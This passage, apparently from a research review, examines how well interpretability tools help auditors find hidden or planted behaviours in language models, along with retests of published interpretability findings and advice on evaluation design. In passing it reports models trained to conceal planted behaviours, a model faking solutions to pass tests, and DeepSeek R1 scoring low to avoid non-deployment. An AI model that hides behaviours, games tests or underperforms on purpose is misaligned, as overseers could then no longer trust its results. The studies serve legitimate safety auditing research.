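| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the models worked better than any tool when they explained themselves faithfully. When they gave no reasons or false ones, relevance patching, a form of attribution that modifies the usual backward calculation through the network, did best. The logit lens, SAE features and circuit tracing added almost nothing in any column, and sometimes seemed to hinder the investigation.

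The faithful column shows that asking the models for their reasons was a better source of information than relevance patching. The investigators with tools did not see those reasons, so the column doesn't show what relevance patching would have added for someone who had also asked, which is the comparison in the bound.

The investigator with only ten decisions also didn't make the best use of them. Zhong and colleagues wrote a simple program that samples decision trees, keeps those consistent with the ten decisions, and takes a majority vote. Without looking inside the model, it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three columns, and with misleading explanations it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. The program has an unfair advantage because it was written with the knowledge that the rule is a tree, which an auditor of a real model would not have. But some of the improvement that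 relevance patching appears to provide could evidently come from reasoning better about the same examples.

The tool's advantage also depends on how many questions an investigator without it may ask. When there were only three decisions to learn from, relevance patching led by about 10 points if the models gave no explanation or a misleading one. The gap narrowed with more decisions.

For the most complex rules, every method scored close to 60% or below on prediction. Relevance patching still made investigators much better at naming the attributes in the rule, with an F1 score of 57%, against 34% for investigators who saw only the ten decisions. They knew which attributes the model used but could not work out the thresholds, so a test of prediction alone would have missed most of what the tool contributed.

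Zhong and colleagues then had an AI agent try to build a better investigator. The agent ran 78 experiments over about 25 hours and beat relevance patching by one or two points, mostly by combining and presenting known signals better.

### Reading the topic or the decision

To find out why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues analysed the importance scores each tool gave to a car's attributes. These scores can vary for three reasons. A tool may always give some attributes, such as brand, high scores. Its scores may depend on the attribute's value, such as BMW or Toyota. Or it may give higher scores to attributes that the model's rule uses. The researchers calculated how much of the variation each factor explained, adding the factors in that order.

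| Tool | Which attribute it is | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Simple gradient attribution | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens mostly picked up the topic. It gave some attributes high scores across models, whether or not the rule used them. An investigator who sees "price" and "brand" in the readout may think they reveal the rule, when they only show that the input is about cars. The SAE scores were almost unrelated to any of the three factors.

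The order of the factors should make little difference here, because the researchers drew each rule's attributes at random. But the analysis covers only five attributes in 80 models, and it reduces each tool's output to one number per attribute. A tool whose output encoded the rule in some other way would get no credit. Wang and colleagues' retraining suggests that some of the logit lens's failure may also come from the damage that training did to these models.

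### Does the tool report more than the input?

A tool that describes activations in words can fail more subtly, because it may answer from the model's input. As Li and colleagues found, the best such tool did no better than a language model that saw only the text. The table gives the averages over six kinds of factual question, including those for a second tool, Patchscopes:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
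|---|---|---|
| LIT, trained to answer questions about activations | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, which needs no training | 38% | 27% |
| Input text only | 64% | 68% |

They then checked whether the activations contain enough of the input to explain the tools' success. They trained a separate model to reconstruct text from activations, and gave its imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary language model. This two-step method scored 82% on questions about countries' currencies, compared with 79% for LIT, and 76% on questions about which sport an athlete plays, compared with 84% for LIT. These results show that reconstruction could account for most of LIT's score, though they don't prove that LIT reconstructs the input.

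A fairer test needs facts that the model has learned but that are in neither the input nor the tool. Li and colleagues trained models on biographies of imaginary people. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the people's attributes matched the associations of their names, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the attributes between people. When both the names and the attributes were invented, both tools scored zero on all six attributes, although the models had learned the facts.

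Li and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which they trained the language model behind the tool, but not the model under study, on the invented facts. A faithful tool should have found nothing, but LIT gave the "right" answers 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute. The lowest score is close to guessing, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the highest suggests that the answers came from what the tool's own language model had learned.

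These results apply to two methods and to models with about 8 billion parameters. An activation oracle that outputs a Taboo model's secret word gives information that isn't in the prompt, but the secret is an ordinary English word that the oracle has already learned. This doesn't show that an oracle could report a fact it hasn't learned.

### AuditBench and the value of good questions

Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools in a setting closer to a real audit. Their investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat freely with a model that hid a planted behaviour. After writing 25,000 tokens, the investigator submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

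With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. Three other tools let the investigator prompt the model in different ways, such as having the model continue raw text outside the chat format. By themselves, these tools did not raise the success rate (34.5–35.0%). But when a second language model wrote many varied prompts for them, the rate rose to 51.6–58.0%, the best results in the study.

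Both versions of the raw-text tool gave the same access to the model, so the improvement of about 23 points came entirely from help in using it. A researcher who compared plain chat with an interpretability tool that came with similar help could easily mistake the benefit of the help for the benefit of seeing the model's internals.

The tools that used model internals helped on only some models. Average success rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against disclosing it. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered success by 3 to 4 points compared with chat alone. A tool that steers models towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported faults they did not have.

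The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Some models were biased against AI regulation, and the investigator with chat alone discovered this in one of 16 runs. With an SAE it succeeded in eight, because features about AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. Two of the prompting tools, with help from the second model, each succeeded in 15, so the SAE improved on chat alone but did worse than these two tools.

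Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons why accurate evidence often failed to help their investigator. It neglected some tools, and never used the plain raw-text tool in two thirds of the runs where that tool was available. Noisy output distracted it from questions that would have worked. It also sometimes saw the right evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis. For example, an SAE showed features about the input format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed that the model was faking solutions to pass tests.

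Zhong and colleagues object that *AuditBench* does not control what the models reveal or limit how many questions investigators can ask, which makes it hard to isolate the signal from a tool. This is a good reason not to use the benchmark to measure how much information a tool's output contains. The objection matters less for deciding whether to adopt a tool, because real auditors can usually ask as many questions as they like.

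### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, moved the comparison to behaviours that nobody had planted. Their pipeline, CHIVE, collects 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. A language model flags odd behaviour, and an agent then edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses, and measures how the rate of the behaviour changes.

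In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min). It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the true range is 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names evidently caused it.

For each edit, the claim is that it changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and excluded the claims in between. Excluding them is sensible because the difference between two sets of 30 responses can have a standard error of up to 13 points. The labels come from measurements, so nobody has to know what happened inside the model to assign them.

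A second language model, the predictor, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions it could also consult one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, an SAE or a natural-language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA describes an activation in English and is trained so that a second network can rebuild the activation from the description. All three tools had helped investigators in earlier tests on fine-tuned models. The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

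| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor. With Opus, changing the number of consultations or the amount of output never moved the result by more than 0.012. The tools also did not help on a second model, Qwen3-8B, or on the full set of claims, which included those later removed for having vague or muddled causes.

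The tools did affect the predictor's answers. The NLA's descriptions made the predictor more inclined to expect an edit to have no effect, so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly connected the two as cause and effect for only three of 479 true claims.

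The NLA's descriptions sometimes misled the predictor. In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that the default setting was irrelevant. Without the NLA, the predictor had noticed where the name appeared and leaned towards the right answer.

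Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools did better on planted behaviours because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces, which an investigator can spot as concepts absent from the prompt. In natural cases, the cause is usually part of the prompt, and the difficulty is telling which part.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, argues more formally that reading a model's internals can outperform reading the conversation only when the conversation doesn't settle the question. The CHIVE claims met that condition, since investigators who read only the conversation still made plenty of errors, but the tools did not correct them. It is unknown how many of those errors any tool could correct, because some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

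Denamganaï also found a weakness in one NLA that may help explain the result. In all 320 comparisons, its description of an activation fitted that activation better than a description of a different one did. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, the true version fitted better only 60.2% of the time, which with 35 cases is about 1.5 standard errors above chance. An NLA can thus capture the general subject of an activation but get wrong the detail that a prediction depends on.

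Karvonen and colleagues also used their data to test whether a model has privileged access to its own workings. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of edits on themselves and on each other, with the same evidence about each. Neither model predicted the effects on itself better than the other model did. Even a positive result in such tests would not necessarily show privileged access. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model can be better at explaining its own activations merely because another model would first have to translate them.

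### Why the result may not settle the tools' value

Several members of the CHIVE team work at Anthropic, which uses these tools in its safety reports. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why the tools may still be useful in those reports. First, anyone who can run the model can check what a prompt edit does, but auditors mostly use interpretability when no such check exists. Second, most of the CHIVE behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes, and more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations in the activations.

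Safety reports also tend to make claims about what a model believed, for example that it regarded bypassing a permission as legitimate. Detecting such a belief could be valuable even if it doesn't predict the effect of an edit. But the team points out that this claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission without that belief, and the tools failed to improve predictions of this kind. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as no more than "suggestive evidence".

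A member of the team, commenting on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, calls the test fair and the result a negative update. They argue that the case for interpretability is strongest where behavioural tests are hard to run. For example, a model might behave well only because it suspects it is being tested, or its answers might have flaws too subtle for people to notice. It is also difficult to build a convincing scenario in which a model could kill someone.

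This is a reasonable defence of looking for uses elsewhere, but it isn't evidence that the tools work there. The blog post concedes that most case studies in safety reports include no comparison with someone who only read the transcript.

CHIVE made a similar comparison for four published cases in which an NLA had suggested why a model misbehaved. In one, the model kept repeating a wrong answer that its own reasoning contradicted, apparently because it had memorised a mislabelled problem. CHIVE described each behaviour, without its cause, to two language models trained before the cases were published, so they could not have remembered the answers. For every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Whoever wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made them easier to guess. A list of guesses also doesn't show which one is right,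 so a tool could still be useful for choosing between them, although the tools failed at that task in CHIVE.

### The investigator's skill

A tool's measured benefit can rise or fall as investigators become more skilled. Investigators who read and question well need the tool less, but those who interpret its output well get more from it.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report a benefit that may depend on a weak reader. They asked Qwen3-8B to work out a blogger's age group, the period of a book, and the native language of an essay's author. Qwen did better with an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than with the text, for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. This suggests that the activations held information that Qwen could not otherwise report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor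 who could use Opus would have less need for the NLA.

A strong model won't necessarily use a tool well. In CHIVE, the NLA barely affected Opus and GPT-5.5 but lowered Gemini's AUROC by 0.14. A study that tested only Gemini would have made NLAs look seriously harmful.

Skill becomes a confounder when different investigators use different tools, or when someone compares results across papers. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in *AuditBench*, GPT-5.1 in *Pando*, and Opus 4.8 in the main CHIVE results. If SAEs help in one study and not in another, the difference may be due to the investigator as much as to the SAE or the behaviour. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) found that more capable models tended to be better at judging whether research had been sabotaged, with a correlation of 0.59 across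 nine models. This is not a causal estimate, because the models also differ in other ways.

Comparing the same investigator with and without the tool removes this confounding, but having the tool can still change how the investigator behaves, regardless of what the tool's output contains. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested for this effect. A small language model wrote audit reports on 60 passages of AI policy, using interpretability readouts from another model that had processed the passage. As a placebo, one condition used readouts from the wrong passage.

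The auditor cited an average of 10.13 pieces of evidence per report with the right readouts and 9.65 with the wrong ones. In 39 of the 60 placebo cases, reviewers rated the report as largely correct but its use of evidence as poor. The auditor had drawn its conclusions from the passage and cited irrelevant readouts to support them, and only three of those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. A reader who saw only the finished reports could easily have thought the conclusions came from the readouts rather than the passage.

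## Published results tested again

A published interpretability result usually rests on one team's agents and analysis, and a quirk in either could have produced it. Other researchers can check the result by rerunning the code, repeating the study on new agents, or testing its claim with a different experiment. A result can pass one of these checks and fail another.

### What each kind of retest can reveal

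In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) classify retests by whether the data and the analysis stay the same. They call a result reproducible if the same data and analysis give it again, replicable if it holds with new data, robust if it holds under a new analysis of the same data, and generalisable if it holds when both change. In an interpretability study, the agent can also change, and most of the confounders come from the agent and its environment.

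| Retest | What it can expose | What it would repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Same code, same agent | Missing code or settings, noise in the investigator's runs | Bugs, and every confounder in the original design |
| Same design, new agents | Dependence on one training seed or one unusually competent agent | An easy environment, narrow data coverage, a flawed analysis |
| Same claim, different design | Easy tasks, narrow coverage, misleading measures, information available without the tool | Any assumption that both designs share |

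Rerunning code is the weakest check, but it still finds problems. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a system that reruns and checks interpretability studies written by AI agents. One study had reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's output and the full model's, but all three reruns gave about 0.72, a small discrepancy. Another study concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit with a performance score of −4.2%. In a third, disabling the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components. Rerunning the code could reproduce both numbers exactly and still miss the mistakes, which were in the conclusions.

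A retest can also fail when the original result is correct. Pineau and colleagues cite a study in which 63.5% of results from 255 papers replicated. The rate was 85% when the original researchers helped and 4% when they didn't reply. Part of this gap may exist because researchers who trust their own results are more willing to help, but some of the failures probably came from details missing from the papers.

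In 2026, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a challenge that invited researchers to retest published work, noting that such studies often lack a venue. Entries could compare a method with stronger baselines, test which of its parts matter, try it on other models and tasks, or use better measures of success.

### Moving the bricks in Breakout

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. They found 11 papers, out of 90, that used the maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims. Forty of the claims were explanations of what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did. Only three claims came with further experiments, and one of those experiments just collected saliency maps from more games.

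In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Saliency maps often highlight the area around a "tunnel" through the wall, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If this well-known claim is true, the highlighting should move with the tunnel.

Atrey and colleagues trained their own agent and used a version of the game whose state they could edit. They shifted the bricks sideways and had the game render the new picture. Saliency methods usually blur or paint over pixels instead, which produces pictures the game would never show. The highlighting on the tunnel weakened when the bricks were moved left and strengthened when they were moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original pattern.

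This counts against the general claim about tunnels, but the map could still describe the agent accurately. If the agent nearly always opened its tunnel in the same place during training, it may have learned to use a tunnel only there. That would be a gap in the training data, which more saliency maps from ordinary games would not have revealed.

The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The score display was often as salient as the player's character. Amidar is deterministic, so the agent could have been using the score to look up where it was in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues tried resetting the displayed score to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and counting it down from 3,000. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, often because it died early, but the score stayed about as salient as before. The correlations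 between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was significant. The score apparently did matter to the agent, as the maps suggested, but the maps gave little indication of how.

Atrey and colleagues also tested the apparent tendency of enemies to become more salient as they approach, which one would expect if the agent had learned to avoid them. When they changed the enemies' positions, distance had almost no effect on saliency (correlations between −0.06 and +0.04). They report no relationship in the recorded game either, which is a slight overstatement, because one enemy was significantly more salient when it was close (a correlation of −0.28) and another significantly less (+0.12). But successive frames are very similar, so the p-values for these correlations are probably too small, and the intervention is better evidence.

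Hardly anyone had been testing interpretations of saliency maps, and the results for three hypotheses in two games show that a plausible interpretation can fail its first test. These cases are too few to estimate how many of the 46 published claims are wrong.

### Explaining decisions by past games

Some retests try to rebuild the original method. In 2023, Deshmukh and colleagues proposed explaining an agent's decision by pointing to the recorded games, or trajectories, it had learned from. Their method converts each trajectory into a list of numbers, groups similar trajectories, and retrains the agent once for each group, leaving that group out. If leaving out a group changes what the agent does in some situation, the method can attribute the original decision to that group.

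Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, retested the four main claims. They had part of the code for Grid-World, where an agent crosses a small grid to reach a green square. They had no code for the submarine game Seaquest or the running robot HalfCheetah, so they wrote everything for those from scratch. They also added the Atari games Breakout and Q*Bert.

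| Claim | Held in | Failed or remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a group lowers the agent's estimated value of the starting position | Grid-World, Seaquest, Breakout | HalfCheetah, Q*Bert |
| Each group shares a recognisable behaviour | Grid-World | One of three behaviours found in Seaquest, none in the other games |
| Trajectories far from the agent's position can influence its decision | Grid-World | Not established elsewhere |
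| People can pick out the trajectories that influenced a decision | – | Similar results in Grid-World, but too few participants |

The method worked on Grid-World, which was both an easy environment and the only one with original code, so the results don't show whether difficulty or the lack of original code explains the failures on harder environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also used a different set of actions from the original in their version of Seaquest and could not train their agents for long, either of which could explain a failure.

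Even the successes show only small effects. In Grid-World, the estimated value of the starting state was 0.307 with all the data and between 0.287 and 0.305 with a group of trajectories removed. Losing any data might make an agent slightly worse, so removing the same number of trajectories at random would be a useful control. The average values closely matched the original paper's, but one measure of how much the data changed averaged 0.110, compared with 0.030 originally.

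Another result depended on the amount of data. With 60 trajectories, all the trajectories in a group had the same length, which looked like a further shared behaviour. This pattern disappeared with 250 trajectories, but the three behaviours that Deshmukh and colleagues had described remained.

The human study had 20 participants, twice as many as the original. Each saw four trajectories for a decision, two of which the method had selected. About 72.5% chose one of those two as the best explanation, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This result can't show that the selected trajectories influenced the agent, because people may prefer trajectories that look relevant, whatever the agent learned from them.

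### Rhymes in smaller models

A retest can reproduce what a study observed without supporting the study's explanation. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it writes the line. As part of their evidence, they suppressed the features for the expected rhyme and added one for another word. This changed the ending only when they intervened at the line break, several words before the rhyme.

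In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried this on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The features came from six cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs but have features that can write to several later layers. In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, the intervention worked at exactly one position, as in the original. But that position was at the end of the prompt, next to the rhyme, and the new word reached a substantial probability in only two combinations. Random features also had their largest effects at the end. A single peak may therefore show only where any intervention most affects the next word.

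Jacopin then ended the prompt at the line break, so the model had a whole line to plan. With one transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, the added word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 attempts. The number of lines ending in the new rhyme rose from 21 to 38 (p = 0.03), which would be weak evidence of planning, but some of those lines ended in the added word itself. Without them, the counts were 17 and 23, a difference that could easily be chance.

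These failures could be due to smaller models, poorer transcoders or the way Jacopin selected features. The choice of feature alone can make a large difference. In one combination, replacing the added feature raised the best effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline probability, although the final probability was still under 1%.

Jacopin also ran a test without the transcoder, replacing all of Gemma's activations at the line break with those from an almost identical poem whose previous line ended in a different rhyme. The new line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the replacement (p = 0.12). Transcoder quality can't explain that result, but model size still can. Llama 3.2 1B was unsuitable for the test because it produced the required rhymes at most 8% of the time, and a model has to rhyme competently before anyone can test whether it plans.

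Jacopin presents the result as a possible limit on where the original finding applies, not as a refutation. During the study, Jacopin also found a bug in the code behind their own earlier work. The code had read activations from the wrong point in the network and reported active rhyme features at the end of the prompt, and rerunning it would have given the same result. At the correct point, those features' activations were exactly zero.

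### Choosing and testing on the same data

Repeating a study on new data also guards against testing a finding on the same data used to choose it. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 useless features and 100 examples, half of them positive. On average, the features will be right about 50% of the time, but the best of the 1,000 will typically score about 66% by luck. That feature will score the same if the researcher tests it again on those 100 examples, but it should fall to about 50% on 100 new ones.

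Selection can hide a feature as well as create one. Langosco and colleagues showed that CoinRun agents run past a coin in an unusual place, then applied the tools from *Understanding RL Vision* to these altered levels. One feature had clearly seemed to detect coins on ordinary levels, but no feature did so consistently on the altered ones. The coin also generally no longer had a positive weight in the agent's estimate of success.

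A commenter on a forum post about these experiments pointed out that the researchers had used the altered levels both to choose the most important directions in the agent's activations and to measure how those directions affected its estimate. The coin direction could still have had some effect but been too weak to be chosen. A better test would choose the directions on ordinary levels and then measure the same ones on the altered levels. If the coin direction mattered less there, a further measurement could show whether moved coins activate it less or whether the later layers give it less weight.

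The commenter gave a similar warning about labels. The tool illustrates each feature with the images that activate it most. For one feature, all of these images contained buzzsaws, although the feature often responded to platforms without buzzsaws. The finding that the agent ignores the coin came from watching it play, so none of this affects it.

Double use of data is a form of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a false relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They distinguish eight types in three families:

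- The training and test data are not properly separate, for example because researchers chose features using both.
- The model uses information it shouldn't have, such as a patient's blood-pressure medication when predicting high blood pressure.
- The test data don't represent the cases that the claim is about, for example because the same patients appear in training and testing but the claim concerns new patients.

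A literature search found 22 reviews from 17 fields that reported leakage, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the count on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. These are minimum counts of known cases and don't estimate how common leakage is, because the search was for papers that report errors.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed studies of civil war prediction. Four papers had claimed that complex machine-learning models did much better than logistic regression, a far older method, but all four had leakage. One had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. With the errors corrected, the complex models were no longer substantively better. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, and rerunning the code would have reproduced them, so Kapoor and Narayanan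 count a result as reproducible only if the analysis is also correct.

Their survey covers studies that use a model's predictive performance as evidence for a scientific claim. It doesn't include interpretability, but probing closely fits this description because it uses a small classifier's accuracy as evidence of what a network represents. A researcher who tries a probe on every layer and reports the best test score has used the test data to choose the layer. Frames from one game that appear in both the training and test sets are like repeated observations of one patient. They can make a probe seem to generalise when it was only trained on nearly identical frames.

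### When the answer key is wrong or remembered

When a model has no planted behaviour to find, researchers sometimes score a new tool by whether it reproduces a published explanation. Haklay and colleagues scored their AI agent against six published circuit analyses. The circuits had 8 to 64 components and came from GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models. Claude Opus 4.1 ran experiments on each component and described its role, and GPT-5 matched the description to one of the published roles.

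Some of the answers in the key were doubtful. One published analysis labelled attention head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The AI agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The original label came from a specific task, working out who receives something in a sentence, so the label may fit better there. But an investigator who accurately described the head's behaviour on general text would lose marks for disagreeing with the key.

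The AI agent had also seen at least one of the keys. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the GPT-2 version of the same task, and without running any experiments, it listed the circuit's heads by layer and number and described what they did. Its answer included every head in at least five of the six published groups, and added two heads to one of them. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit.

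This was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terminology, and gave explanations that didn't match the key perfectly. On another task, it showed no sign of recalling the paper but guessed a mechanism similar to the published one.

To see whether Claude was using the experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed noise into their results:

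(1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result.

At α = 0 Claude received the real results, and at α = 1 it received only shuffled ones. Accuracy changed little up to about α = 0.7 and then fell substantially. Memory alone can't explain the performance, because Claude would then have done equally well with only shuffled results.

The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret, because Claude may have been relying on memory or may have detected the pattern despite the noise. If a head puts 90% of its attention on one name, mixing at α = 0.7 still leaves about 27% there, and over many prompts the name would stand out because the noise falls in different places. The drop at high noise also doesn't rule out that Claude used memory when the evidence was clean. It may have followed the evidence when it contradicted what it remembered and used memory to fill gaps when the two agreed.

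Agreement with published labels can be much weaker evidence that a tool works if the tool's language model remembers those labels. Suppose 80% of the published labels are right and a working tool finds the true role 90% of the time. It will agree with the labels about 72% of the time, ignoring cases where both make the same mistake. A useless tool that guesses among six roles will agree about 17% of the time, so if a tool initially seemed to have an even chance of working, one agreement raises that chance to about 81%. But if the useless tool's language model remembers 70% of the labels and guesses the rest, it will agree about 75% of the time. The same agreement then leaves the chance at about 49%, so it is no evidence that the tool works.

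In this example, a tool that was always correct would agree with the key only 80% of the time, so a tool that matched every label would probably have learned the labels from another source.

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good grouping should put interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18 across five tasks, the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the AI agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. Memorisation can still raise a tool's score, because a tool that remembers a good grouping can reproduce it. The measure also doesn't test the description of each group, so a tool could sort the heads correctly and still misdescribe what they all do.

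## How to design an evaluation that isolates the method

Suppose two groups have each built a tool for working out an agent's goal, and each has tested it only on its own agents. A third group wants to know which tool works better. Because it can train new agents, it can keep differences in competence, random seed, task difficulty and data coverage from determining the result. Its agents play an invented game that rewards them for finding a ring in a maze.

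### Stating the estimand

The researchers can't assume that an agent's goal is to find rings, because it may have learned to look for anything red, or for whatever lies in a certain corner. They therefore measure what each agent does when offered a choice between two objects, such as a red ball and a blue ring. They test 12 pairs of objects, each in 200 mazes.

An investigator sees the output of one tool and recordings of the agent in ordinary mazes, then writes down the agent's goal and predicts how often the agent will choose the first object in each pair. The score is 100 minus the average error in percentage points. The researchers don't have to discard agents that failed to learn, because an investigator can score well on an agent with no goal by predicting 50% for every pair.

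The estimand is the average of Yᴬ − Yᴮ, the difference between the scores with tool A and tool B on the same agent. The average covers agents from this training procedure, split evenly between broad and narrow data and between easy and hard mazes. The researchers also specify the layer each tool reads, the investigator and its budget. A third investigator gets the recordings but no tool, because the better tool may still add nothing.

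### Crossing coverage with difficulty

The researchers train 48 agents, each with its own seed:

| | Easy (5 × 5 mazes) | Hard (15 × 15 mazes) |
|---|---|---|
| Broad data (the ring's colour and position vary) | 12 agents | 12 agents |
| Narrow data (the ring is always red and in the top right corner) | 12 agents | 12 agents |

Crossing two factors means combining every level of one with every level of the other. If the researchers had used small mazes for all the narrow agents and large ones for all the broad agents, they could not have told the effects of coverage and difficulty apart. Crossing doesn't require more agents, because each agent counts towards both comparisons. Arghal and colleagues varied grid size and wall density in a similar way, but with a single language model, so they couldn't measure how much agents differ.

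*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann et al., 2023) recommends separate seeds for the agent and its environment. If they share a seed, a larger network uses more random numbers to set its initial weights, so the environment starts differently than it would with a smaller network and the same seed.

### Test mazes that separate the cues

In the narrow training mazes, colour, shape and position always go together, so the test mazes have to separate them. Before running either tool, the researchers write down what each plausible goal predicts for the 12 pairs of objects. If "go to red things" and "go to rings" predict the same choice for 11 of the pairs, a wrong answer will score almost as well as the right one, and the researchers need different pairs. They should also run each maze twice, swapping the two objects the second time, so that a habit of going to the nearest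 object doesn't look like a preference for rings.

The wording of a task can give a language model conflicting cues, as in an example Gerson and Aditya describe in an Alignment Forum post. After reading that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50% on an arithmetic test, DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs. This looked like self-preservation, but the instructions also stated that the testers wanted to determine whether the model could be deployed. In its written reasoning, the model often interpreted this as a request to score low. After the researchers edited the materials to clarify what the user wanted, the rate fell to 4.2%.

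Gerson and Aditya conclude that ambiguity fully explains the behaviour, but the edits that changed the ambiguity also made the document longer and moved the consequences of a high score into a changelog, with a note that the section had been removed so that models would not see it. If these other changes made the model pay less attention to the consequences, it would also have stopped scoring low. Making one edit at a time would separate the two explanations.

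Three of their design principles apply to most evaluations. The instructions should have one clear meaning, the environment should not give the model both a bad action and a reason to take it, and the situation should be realistic. The other two principles, which favour surprising behaviour with several possible causes, are useful for practising investigations but matter less when researchers can measure the right answer.

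### Randomise, stratify, match or adjust

| Technique | When to use it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise | The researchers control the variable | Imbalance by chance in a small study |
| Stratify | They know the variable in advance and it has few levels | Too few agents in some cells |
| Match | The agents already exist and differ a lot | Dropping agents without a partner changes the population |
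| Adjust | They can measure the variable before using the tools but can't balance it | The statistical model may be wrong |

In the maze study, the researchers randomly assign seeds to cells. If they can run only one tool on each agent, they should randomise within each cell, so that six of the cell's 12 agents get each tool. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* cites a meta-analysis of animal studies of multiple sclerosis in which studies that did not randomise reported effects twice as large, on average, as those that did.

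Researchers can't randomise competence directly, because it emerges from training, but they can assign things that influence it. If they want to know the effect of training data, they also shouldn't adjust for competence, because it is then a mediator. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns that adjusting for variables measured after a treatment is "almost always a bad idea".

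When researchers compare two tools, each agent's competence is fixed before either tool runs and neither tool changes it, so they can safely report tool A's lead over tool B separately for more and less competent agents. But they can't conclude that making an agent more competent would change A's lead, because the more competent agents may also differ in other ways. To test that, they have to vary competence themselves.

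### Three imperfect ways to vary competence

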